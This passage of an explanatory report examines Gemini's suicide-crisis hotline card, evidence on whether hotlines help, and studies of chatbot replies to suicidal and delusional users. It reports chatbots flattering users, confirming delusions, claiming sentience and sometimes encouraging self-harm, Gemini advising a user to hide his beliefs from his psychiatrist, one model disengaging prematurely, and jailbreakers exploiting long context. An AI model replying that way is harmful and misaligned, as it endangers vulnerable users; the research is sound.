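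Liao and colleagues counted a risk as recognized if another language model judged that the chatbot's replies mostly matched the risk's seriousness. Their result therefore describes the chat model and doesn't show whether Google's hotline card appeared. Every simulated user was suicidal, so the test could not reveal false alarms, and a chatbot that treated everybody as suicidal would have scored perfectly. Recognizing a crisis was also only weakly linked to replying safely. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) likewise describes research in which chatbots spotted distress well but often failed to refer users to help.

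Tests of whether a crisis panel appears are rarer. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, cites one in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal ideation. The test was small, and Moen writes for the maker of a competing kind of app, but Google could publish a similar figure for its card.

### Where detection breaks down

Many people don't say outright that they want to die. Some use slang such as "unalive", which a developer can add to the training data, but this works only until the slang changes. Vague despair is harder to detect. Krishnan and colleagues found that passive suicidal thoughts were the most difficult level for every method, and none scored above 0.324 on it. They suspect that the text of a single post often doesn't contain enough information to tell such thoughts from general distress.

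A user may also reveal the danger gradually, so that no single message crosses the threshold. *TherapyProbe* (2026) tested three mental health chatbots that had passed direct crisis tests. All three failed when a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns, as did all six models in a follow-up. A detector that reads the whole conversation should do better, though the chatbots in this test presumably had access to the earlier turns and still failed.

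Fiction makes detection harder because a novelist writing a suicide scene can set off a false alarm, and someone in real danger can present a farewell note as a creative exercise. Anthropic shows its banner for fiction too, which is workable because an unnecessary banner barely inconveniences the novelist. The chat models have more trouble with fiction. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found most models too willing to help with suicide-related writing even when the user's distress was apparent. "Models aren't great at detecting that", its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Fried and Mills. A shared role-play like the one in the Gavalas case is even harder to detect, because a classifier trained on plain statements of suicidal intent could easily miss a death described in the story's own terms.

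Much less is known about languages other than English. Nelson and colleagues and Krishnan and colleagues tested only English text. Liao and colleagues designed their simulated users for Singapore, where people mix English with Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, but they don't report recognition rates for each language. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tests suicide risk assessment in Chinese group chats, using messages from public Telegram groups. To protect the people who wrote the messages, its creators will share the data only with accredited research institutions that work on mental health or suicide prevention, so a chatbot company may not be able to use it.

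## The hotline card and whether it gets people help

When Gemini detects a possible suicidal crisis, it shows the hotline card. The card helps only if the user contacts someone, gets an answer and benefits from the conversation. Google's announcement gives no figures for these steps, but researchers have studied each one in other settings.

### What the user sees

According to Jones Bell and Richardson, Google designed the wording that goes with the card's four options to encourage people to seek help. The two executives also write that the option to get help remains available for the rest of the conversation "once the interface is activated", but the post doesn't define "activated". Tolomia took this to mean that the card stays after a user engages with it. A trade summary of The Verge's report uses "once triggered" instead, which suggests that the card stays once Gemini has shown it. The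 second reading seems more natural, since Google's sentence doesn't mention anything the user does.

The difference matters because many people don't contact a hotline when they first see one. If the card stays only for users who tap it, those who hesitate lose it, even though some might be readier to reach out an hour later. Engadget also noticed that the card in Google's picture has an option to dismiss it. Google doesn't explain what stays on the screen after that.

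YouTube, which Google also owns, doesn't let viewers dismiss the panel that offers them a crisis service, according to Google's *Crisis resource panels*, and some searches lead first to a "pause page" that offers to connect them to one. Google adds that the panels may not be available in all countries and languages. There is still a reasonable case for letting Gemini's users close the card. YouTube's panel appears with search results, which viewers soon leave, whereas a card in a chat could stay on screen through hours of conversation after a false alarm.

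### How many people use a hotline they are shown

About three-quarters of Americans had at least heard of the 988 hotline by 2025, according to the nonprofit Partnership to End Addiction. But *988 Contacted More Than 16 Million Times* reports an estimate by Jonathan Purtle of New York University and colleagues that only 2.4% of people had ever used it by the end of 2024. So in the United States, the card's main contribution is to offer the hotline at the right moment and make it easier to reach.

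The best evidence on whether a hotline card gets people help comes from Koko, an anonymous app where people post about their problems and other users reply. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, randomly divided 39,450 new users into two groups. Koko's classifier, with human moderators for the uncertain cases, flagged posts by 1,580 of them as possible crises. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services, and the control group then used the app as usual. In the treatment group, a bot asked people how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely". The bot asked the others what was stopping them, and they could tap a reason to read a few sentences that addressed it.

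Some hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who replied, 48.9% in the treatment group said yes, against 39.8% in the control group. But only 41.3% replied. If nobody else used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. Going by the control group, a plain list of hotlines gets between one in six and two in five people to try one. Addressing people's worries adds four to nine percentage points.

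Even the lower figures could be too high, because they depend on what people said, and "tried" might mean only that they opened a link. Some users had told the bot that they weren't in crisis at all. Among those of them who replied to the follow-up, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people were in crisis after all. That's possible, and if so, a hotline card is useful even to some users who insist they don't need it. But people may also have answered the question loosely. (One of the three researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko.)

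A Dutch trial avoided this problem by counting clicks. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited people who were taking an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the national helpline's website. About 70% of the people who take this test have severe suicidal thoughts, yet fewer than 10% normally go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The researchers randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe thoughts and little intention of making contact to read either general advice or a message tailored to their own reason for holding back. The tailored message included quotes from counselors and from someone who had sought help.

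The 772 people who reached the end saw two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". The helpline was chosen by 33.1% of those given the tailored message and 35.7% of those given the general advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did make people rate themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, but nobody could check whether they did.

The more useful result for Google may be that about a third of each group pressed the button, while fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers even visit the contact page. The comparison is rough because the people in the trial had volunteered for a study and stayed to the end. If everyone who dropped out is counted as not having pressed the button, the share falls to between 20% and 24%. That is still at least twice the usual rate, even though the participants had said they were reluctant, so it gives some support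 to the one-touch design.

Repeated prompts did much worse in a third study. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Koko method for 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Participants received six short surveys a day on their phones for two weeks. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, ResourceBot offered crisis services and responses to their objections. It was sent 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. In follow-up surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service.

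Their main reasons were that they didn't think it would help (46% of follow-ups) or that they had handled things on their own (42%). A third of the participants had ever called a crisis line, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. The study had no control group, and an hour is a short time. Its threshold was also low, so some prompts went to people who had rated their intent at 2 out of 10, but the pattern was the same for those with higher intent. Participants also opened a standing list of crisis services and picked one to look at 199 times over the study, so they weren't avoiding the information.

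Koko's users had just written a post asking strangers for support, while ResourceBot's were paid participants filling in another survey. Someone who tells Gemini about their despair is arguably more like a Koko user. Someone who has talked to it about suicide every day for a month, and has seen the card each time, may be more like a ResourceBot participant. Coppersmith and colleagues note that people easily get used to a fixed pop-up message and ignore it.

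Both American studies also suggest that the text button may be the most important one on Google's card. In Koko's control group, 14.4% of respondents said they had used Crisis Text Line, a texting service, and 4.6% said they had used a suicide hotline. ResourceBot's users asked for text services 81 times and phone services 19 times. Most contacts with 988 are calls, but people who are already typing may prefer to keep typing, especially if someone else is in the room.

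None of these studies involved a general-purpose chatbot, and the wider literature is small. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews 24 studies, only three of which looked at messages to people whose online activity suggested they were at risk. Google could add a good deal to this research by publishing how often people tap each button on its card.

### Whether anyone answers

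The 988 hotline answered about 83% of calls in July 2022 and about 90% in September 2025, according to Legis1's summary of a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. At about 460,000 calls a month, a 90% answer rate leaves some 46,000 unanswered, though some of those callers probably hung up quickly or tried again. The hotline answered between about 82% and nearly 100% of texts, while the number of texts more than tripled. These rates are a large improvement on the hotline that 988 replaced, where about 30% of contacts ended before anyone answered, according to Partnership to End Addiction.

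The button someone presses can also affect where the counselor is. According to GAO, 988 generally sends calls to a center near the caller, but it routes texts and chats by area code or zip code. A person who moved from Ohio to Florida and kept an Ohio phone number may text with a counselor in Ohio, who is less likely to know what help is available in Florida. SAMHSA, which funds 988, plans to start routing texts by approximate location by April 2027.

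Demand for 988 is growing faster than many centers can comfortably handle. Total contacts rose 11.5% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026). By this year, 988 was receiving more than 600,000 contacts a month, and often close to 700,000, according to KFF. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) cites a survey in which 71% of 988 center leaders described their center as understaffed and almost 90% had difficulty getting the resources to hire.

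### Whether talking to a counselor helps

Most people who call 988 say it helped. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called one of 12 centers in 2020 and 2021, on average 13 days after the call. About half had attempted suicide before, and a similar share said they had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called. Almost all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, "a lot" or "a little". But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again since the call.

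The way the study recruited callers probably made these results look better. Counselors asked callers for permission at the end of the call, so they never asked anyone who had hung up in frustration. They also didn't ask callers who needed emergency services. Of the 1,169 people they asked, 900 agreed, and the interviewers tried to reach only some of those. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 437 would have survived without the call. One of the researchers works for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the 988 network.

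Much better evidence on crisis lines is hard to get, because researchers can't ethically turn away suicidal callers to see what happens to them. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review of research from 1990 to 2018, accepted studies without a comparison group.

The ResourceBot participants, by contrast, gave crisis lines 1.1 out of 5. Differences in who was selected for each study probably explain much of the gap. Gould and colleagues interviewed people whose call had gone well enough for a counselor to mention the study. Coppersmith and colleagues recruited people who were still suicidal, so anyone whose problems a hotline had helped to resolve was less likely to be included. The typical caller's experience is presumably between the two, but closer to what Gould's callers reported, since even in a biased sample, 98% of callers would be unlikely to call a mostly useless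 service helpful.

Results for chat and text, which may matter more for Gemini, are good but weaker. In earlier research that Gould and colleagues summarize, about two-thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service found it helpful, and nearly half said they were less suicidal by the end. Nearly 90% of people who contacted Crisis Text Line found the conversation helpful, but that figure includes people who weren't suicidal. These results also came from automated surveys rather than interviews, and people may be more polite to an interviewer.

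In an April 2026 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues used death records from 1999 to mid-2022 to project how many young Americans would have died by suicide if 988 had never launched. Between July 2022 and December 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, 11% fewer than the projected 39,901, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*. In the ten states where the number of answered calls grew most, deaths were 18.2% below the projection.

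Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, also reports that the reduction was smaller among people over 65, who use 988 less, and that the researchers saw no similar change in England. Together with the pattern across states, this makes it fairly likely that 988 saved some lives. The number is much less certain, because suicide rates were falling in the United States overall and the projection assumes that the earlier trend among young people would have continued without 988. States that answered many more calls may also have improved other mental health services.

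### Objections to relying on a hotline

Some people in crisis want to talk, but not to a hotline. Among the Koko users who said they were unlikely to use the crisis services, the most common reason was "I just want to chat" (53.1%). A person who has finally told a chatbot about wanting to die, and gets a phone number in return, may feel dismissed. Google's card partly addresses this by including a chat option and letting the conversation with Gemini continue. But this means that Gemini competes with the hotline for the user's attention, and Gemini replies immediately and is already familiar to the user.

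Fear of the police is another obstacle, which 42.5% of the same Koko users mentioned. Police visits are rare, and Koko's bot told users that they happen in fewer than 1% of cases. Google could put a sentence like that on the card, although the Dutch result suggests it may not help much. For someone who has had a bad experience with the police, even a small chance of a visit can be a good reason not to call. Police seem to have mattered less to the ResourceBot group, who chose that reason only 5 times out of 82.

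It's harder to respond to people who have used a hotline and don't think it can help them. Showing them the card again gives them no new reason to call. Gemini's repeated mentions of a hotline apparently didn't lead Jonathan Gavalas to contact one. Coppersmith and colleagues suggest offering a wider range of help, such as ways to distract oneself or relax, which clinicians include in written safety plans. Gemini could easily do this in its replies, but doing it well takes more judgment than showing a phone number, and a poor suggestion could do harm.

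A single national number also suits some people less well than others. Koko varied its list by country and by problem, so that an American with an eating disorder saw a specialized service. ResourceBot's list included lines for veterans, transgender people and young LGBTQ people. A card that offers only 988 is limited to the services 988 provides. The Trump administration cut 988's specialized line for LGBTQ youth in the summer of 2025. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the administration was working on restoring it, according to Shastri.

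These objections show why many people will not use the card, but they are weak reasons not to show it. If it leads one person in six to contact a hotline, that is a lot of people for a feature that costs Google almost nothing each time it appears. Most people who see the card will probably keep talking to Gemini, so the objections are stronger reasons not to treat the referral as the end of Gemini's responsibility.

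### What the $30 million buys

Google.org's money is meant to help hotlines around the world "scale their capacity", in the words of Jones Bell and Richardson. They don't name the hotlines in their post or say how much each will get.

Google's $30 million over three years is $10 million a year. The US government's budget request for 988 in fiscal year 2027 is $534.6 million for an expected 11 million contacts, according to Shastri. At that rate, about $49 per contact, Google's $10 million would pay for roughly 206,000 contacts a year, a little less than 988's expected weekly volume. The full cost per contact in the United States is higher because states also fund the centers. Hotlines in poorer countries probably cost less to run, so the same money could pay for considerably more contacts there.

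Google's contribution looks small if the card works. Suppose that 0.15% of Gemini's one billion monthly users were in a suicidal crisis in a given month (the weekly rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT), and that the card led 16% of them to contact a hotline, as in the more cautious reading of Koko's control group. Hotlines around the world would receive about 240,000 contacts a month from Gemini users, more than a third of what 988 handles. At 988's federal cost per contact, Google's annual contribution would cover less than one month of these. The number of additional contacts would be lower, because some of these people would have found a hotline without the card, and Gemini already showed a help panel before April. Even so, Google would be sending many people to a service that others mostly fund.

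The ReflexAI partnership is meant to improve training. ReflexAI's platform, Prepare, uses AI to simulate difficult conversations so new volunteers can practice before talking to a real person in distress. Google is contributing $4 million and unpaid technical help from its employees, and ReflexAI will build Gemini into its training software. Tolomia describes the $4 million as part of the funded initiatives, but Google's post is unclear about whether it comes out of the $30 million.

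Some evidence suggests that better training would help callers. In the study by Gould and colleagues, callers' ratings of their counselor were more strongly associated with the outcome than anything else the researchers measured, including how suicidal the caller had been. Callers who felt that the counselor had listened, worked with them on their problems and taken their safety seriously were more likely to say that the call had helped a lot, and less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since. A referral to mental health services made no measurable difference. But people who feel better after a call may remember the counselor more kindly, and the study didn't test whether practicing with a simulation makes counselors better.

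Training also does little about the centers' stated shortage of money to hire people. Hotlines may not be the first to benefit, because the "priority partners" Google names for this stage, Erika's Lighthouse and Educators Thriving, are both education organizations.

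## What Gemini says in a crisis and in long conversations

If someone ignores the hotline card and keeps typing, Gemini keeps replying. Jones Bell and Richardson say these replies should connect people with human support, encourage them to seek help without validating urges to self-harm, and separate "subjective experience from objective fact" rather than confirm false beliefs.

Google hasn't explained how it trains Gemini towards these aims, but its methods are probably similar to those OpenAI and Anthropic have described. OpenAI writes detailed guides to each kind of sensitive conversation, describing the replies it wants and doesn't want. Clinicians write ideal replies to sample messages and rate the replies of different models. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, gets a higher score (a "reward") for better ones, and becomes more likely to write similar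 replies. The rewards draw on feedback from ordinary people and on Anthropic's idea of how Claude should behave.

Experts don't always agree on how a model should reply, though. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and two people guessing at random would agree half the time.

### Sending people to other people

Suppose a user writes, "Rough week. You're easier to talk to than my friends." A bad reply would be, "I'm always here, and I'll never let you down the way people do." A better one would be, "I'm glad it helps to talk. Which of your friends would be easiest to tell about this week?" Under a good rating guide, raters would mark down the first reply for offering the chatbot as a replacement for friends. Many users would prefer that reply, so a developer can't train a model to avoid it just by rewarding whatever users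 like.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond when a user in crisis refuses help. In 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times, and then asked to talk about medieval history. Every chatbot recommended help at the start. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, the most of any chatbot, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal.

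Gemini was therefore following Google's first aim, but rather mechanically. After the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was nearly as persistent with referrals. Hardly any chatbot tried to find out why the user was refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 2% asked what was getting in the way, a question Koko's bot had asked its users with some success.

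The chatbots that stopped making referrals soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner, though the difference was slight for Gemini Flash. Nepal and colleagues don't know why, and they don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be. The user in their tests refused in the same scripted words each time, and they tested the models without the instructions that Google adds in its app.

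### Accepting the feeling but not the urge

A user might write, "I messed up at work again. I feel like I should be punished for it." A bad reply would be, "That makes sense. Sometimes a punishment helps people move on." A good reply acknowledges the user's feelings without agreeing that they should be punished: "That sounds like a miserable day, and you're being very hard on yourself. You don't deserve to be hurt over a mistake. When you say punished, do you mean hurting yourself?"

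The guide has to state this distinction explicitly, because the bad reply sounds sympathetic and a hurried rater could easily approve it. It also has to make clear that asking directly is fine. Otherwise the model may learn that avoiding painful subjects is safest, even though talking about suicidal thoughts can help people.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Most of the messages whose model the researchers could identify were from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been retired, so the figures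 are weak evidence of how Gemini responds.

### Separating the experience from the belief

The third aim concerns delusions, which are beliefs that don't change when the evidence goes against them. Psychiatrists try to acknowledge a patient's distress without agreeing with the delusion, which *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls "non-collusive empathy".

A user might write, "My neighbor's porch light blinks whenever I walk past. I think it's a signal." The light did blink, and the user does feel singled out, but the signal is an interpretation. A bad reply would be, "What a fascinating pattern. Try keeping a log of the blinks." A good one would be, "That sounds unsettling. Lights like that usually have a motion sensor, so I doubt it's meant for you. Have you been sleeping all right?"

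A developer can reward the second reply over the first, but it's easy to push too far. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and testers sometimes found the result excessive. It then reduced the tendency in Claude Opus 4.5. When the company gave both models older conversations in which Claude may have been telling users what they wanted to hear, Haiku corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 10%. Anthropic sees this as a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. (Since it hadn't picked out conversations that had gone wrong, some presumably needed no correction.)

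A user's delusion can also stop a model from acting on distress it has detected. Aquilina and colleagues simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models. In each matched pair, the user's distress grew in the same way, but only one version of the user was delusional. The models detected distress about equally often in both versions, but they suggested outside help or otherwise intervened up to 4.5 times less often when the user was delusional. Even the best of the four open models confirmed the false belief to some degree in 41% of its replies, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in under 5%. The researchers didn't test Gemini.

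Telling the models to assess the user's distress before replying didn't fix this, but telling them to check for delusional beliefs and work out how to respond helped. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports a similar result. In simulated chats with GPT-5 and two small open models, the drift towards delusional language was weaker when the model received a score for how delusional the user's last post was. So a model may need a signal that the user is expressing a delusion and not just unhappiness. A classifier could provide this, but Aquilina and colleagues found that the models that most needed the warning were also unreliable at detecting delusions.

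### Why training can wear off

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a chatbot that correctly gives a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its own rules. Wall Street Journal reporters who collected published chats found a similar pattern with delusions, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*.

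Sycophancy is the best known of these problems. People tend to rate agreement highly, so training on their ratings rewards it. Targeted training can reduce it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship advice, after the company added training data on that subject. But flattery may be less dangerous than accepting a user's delusion. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately and found that some of the most damaging replies contained no praise but took the delusion for granted and continued from there. Training a model only to avoid flattery would miss such replies.

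Models can also mistake a delusion for role-play, because they learn from novels as well as news reports and a delusion often reads like the start of a thriller. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes noted in its written reasoning that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked. Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, justified harmful replies in a similar way. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive. A simple precaution would be for the model to ask, "Are we writing a story, or do you think this is happening?" However, someone who is deluded may well answer that it's a story, and a game can turn into a belief later.

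After hundreds of messages on a story, a model tends to continue it. People who deliberately break chatbots' safety rules exploit this tendency by filling the context with examples of the behavior they want, and someone in a delusion can do the same by accident.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *DelusionEval*, using real chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions. They gave each model part of a conversation, ending with one of the user's messages, and scored its reply. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, while keeping the user's final message the same, raised that rate to 41.1%.

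Memory across chats could prolong these problems. Starting a new chat used to erase the context, but a chatbot that remembers its user can resume the same relationship. Some indirect evidence suggests that such features matter. When the DelusionEval team replayed the conversations to GPT-4o, which had written most of them, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behavior, compared with 86.2% of the originals. The team expected a drop because it had deliberately chosen bad passages, but it also suspects that the original app's memory and hidden instructions made the replies worse. Memory could also help a chatbot reply more carefully on Thursday to a user who mentioned suicide on Monday. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" that give ChatGPT this kind of context.

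Voice may have played a part in the Gavalas case, but it is the factor with the least evidence. People readily apply social rules to machines that show even slight human cues, so they may treat a spoken claim more like something a person told them. But all these experiments used text, and nobody seems to have tested whether the same words persuade a delusional person more when spoken.

### How Gemini handled delusional users

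*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced the first widely used test, a set of 16 scenarios of 12 turns each in which a user's delusion grows. In half of them the user states the delusion openly, and in the other half the user only hints at it. The researchers tested eight models, including Gemini, and some protected users much better than others, according to McGill University. The test conversations are much shorter than those in the cases reported in newspapers, which run to thousands of messages.

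Nicholls and colleagues used a much longer conversation, in which one of them played "Lee" for 116 turns with ChatGPT. Lee is a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, ChatGPT had adopted a name and claimed to be conscious. In December 2025 the researchers gave this history to five models, presenting ChatGPT's replies as each model's own, and followed it with a series of worrying messages. They repeated most of the messages with only the first 50 turns, and again with no history. People who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several measures.

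Gemini 3 Pro's average risk score rose from 0.90 with no conversation history to 2.08 with the full history. Its score for challenging the delusion fell from 1.75 to 0.25 after only 50 turns. With no history, it warned Lee that seeing hidden patterns while stopping psychiatric medication could lead to a crisis, but with the full history it advised him not to tell his psychiatrist what he believed.

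Gemini still argued for Lee's safety, but it did so from inside his delusion. When Lee described death as a way of leaving the simulation, Gemini objected that he would "go offline". Nicholls and colleagues call this "harm reduction within the frame". It may prevent immediate harm, but it works only as long as Lee trusts Gemini's reading of the simulation's rules, and he could decide the next day that Gemini has them wrong. When the researchers later told Gemini about the test and asked it to assess the conversation, it described its own failures accurately. It evidently had the relevant clinical knowledge but didn't use it while responding within the delusion.

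GPT-4o also got worse as the history grew, and Grok was bad throughout. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 improved. With more history, they had more evidence that Lee was unwell, and they responded more firmly. This is encouraging because it means that long conversations don't have to weaken a model's safeguards. The study is small, however, with one invented user and usually a single reply collected for each message.

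*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower decline, in which 15 models received the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and sleepless man who gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on day 26 and first advised him to step back from the chatbot on day 29. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. They offered more comfort as he got worse, but kept discussing his suspicions as if they were reasonable questions.

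The other models failed in different ways. GPT-5.1 recognized the problem and stayed supportive, but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already recommending a break on day 3, when he had only slept badly and noticed something odd. It also referred him to a psychiatrist and said goodbye. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Jonathan Gavalas had upgraded to, also did poorly in DelusionEval. It showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 64.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%, but it's a newer model, so the researchers advise against comparing companies. They also found that newer or larger Gemini models weren't reliably better.

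Three studies with different methods found serious problems in Gemini's replies to delusional users. The newest Gemini model they tested, 3.1 Pro, predates the April announcement. If Google's training against false beliefs is more recent than that model, these studies can't show whether it worked. Google could find out quickly by running the same tests, since Nicholls and colleagues have published their full conversation and prompts.

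### What psychiatrists have learned from chat logs

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), have described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. According to López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, they found in her chat log that ChatGPT had told her a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible, but also that tools for digital resurrection were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. But she had gone days without sleep, was taking a prescribed stimulant, and had urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy".

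Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists, thinks such cases could have several explanations. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom, like the frequent showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as lack of sleep or some drugs can. Or it might make an illness that was already developing start earlier or become more severe. One log isn't enough to determine which of these happened. Sarma and his colleagues therefore prefer "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis", and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adopts the same term because nobody has yet established a causal link.

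Larger collections show patterns but have the same problem. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues reviewed 17 reported cases, and Morrin told Scientific American in *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that chatbots can mirror and build on a user's beliefs with little disagreement. The 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied, with a psychiatrist on the team, contain 391,562 messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% implied that the chatbot was sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it back within the next three messages. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long.

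Romantic messages from chatbots may lead people to become attached, but people who are already attached to a chatbot would also write more romantic messages and stay longer. The sample can't distinguish between these explanations. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. To tell the explanations apart, they would need to compare these people with similar heavy users who stayed well.

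In the replay experiments, the researchers changed the conversation history and the chatbot's replies changed, which establishes that the history affects the replies. The experiments didn't measure how those replies would affect a person. UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could at least show whether symptoms tend to appear before or after heavy use. The case for better replies doesn't depend on whether chatbot use contributes to the illness, because it would be wrong for a friend to tell a psychotic man that his delusion was true even if the friend had played no part in causing it.

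### When a conversation keeps returning to danger

If the user keeps returning to suicide or a delusion, the chatbot can continue with care, drop the persona it has been playing, or end the chat.

Continuing the conversation keeps the person in contact with a chatbot that can still suggest help. Nepal and colleagues recommend borrowing from the training that teaches ordinary people how to respond to someone who is suicidal, including by exploring what is stopping that person from getting help. The danger is that the chatbot replaces other help, because it is always available and each comforting reply makes it a little easier not to call anyone else.

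Dropping the persona deals with the role-play directly. In the Lee experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopped the exchange, told him it wasn't the conscious being it had seemed to be, admitted it had helped build the delusion, and urged him to contact other people. It also told him it wasn't abandoning him. Nicholls and colleagues think the admission matters because a companion that suddenly denies everything may seem to be lying or to have been taken away. GPT-5.2 sometimes recast the earlier conversation as metaphor, which the researchers suspect could feel like gaslighting. But in a few replies, Claude also slipped back into the story while trying to talk Lee out of something.

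A model can learn to change course like this. Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that older ones had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. But one good reply isn't enough, since Gemini broke the fiction several times with Gavalas and the story resumed each time.

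*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) makes the clinical case against simply ending the chat. Therapists consider it unethical to drop a patient suddenly because the patient may feel abandoned, especially after earlier rejection or trauma. People form attachments to chatbots too. Someone who discloses something very painful and gets a stock refusal may feel ashamed and be less willing to tell anyone else.

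Ni and Yang would have the chatbot explain its limits before any crisis. In a crisis, it would slow down, acknowledge the distress, say plainly which rule applies, and offer a choice of next steps, such as drafting a message to a trusted person or planning a call to a helpline. This seems humane, but it's only a proposal, and the evidence for the harm is mainly users' own accounts. Some of their sample lines, such as "Let's take this step together", sound a lot like the companionship that worries other researchers.

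Closing the chat could still help, because it would remove the long history that may make Gemini go along with a delusion. Gemini 3 Pro was much better at challenging Lee's beliefs without that history. But memory could bring the delusion back, and a blank start would also remove the evidence that the user is unwell, which made Claude and GPT-5.2 more careful. It would probably be better to start a new chat that leaves out the delusion but keeps a short note of the risk.

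Claude Opus 4.1 was the only model in these experiments to end a chat. It did so on the last day of the 30-day script, after advising the user on several earlier days to step away. Sterna and colleagues point out that Anthropic gave the model this ability to protect its welfare, not the user's.

Nobody has compared these options with real people in crisis, and it would be hard to do so ethically. On current evidence, the best default is to end the story and keep talking to the person. Closing the chat makes more sense when the model can't stay out of the story for more than a few messages. Even then, the app should first offer the user a way to reach a human, and keep it on the screen after the chat closes.

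## How chatbots score in tests on suicide and self-harm

OpenAI estimates that about twice as many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week as show signs of psychosis or mania, so most people who tell a chatbot that they want to die are probably not delusional. Researchers have also tested how chatbots respond to suicidal users without delusions. They send chatbots prepared questions about suicide, or have another language model play a suicidal user, and then grade the replies.

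### The 2025 baseline

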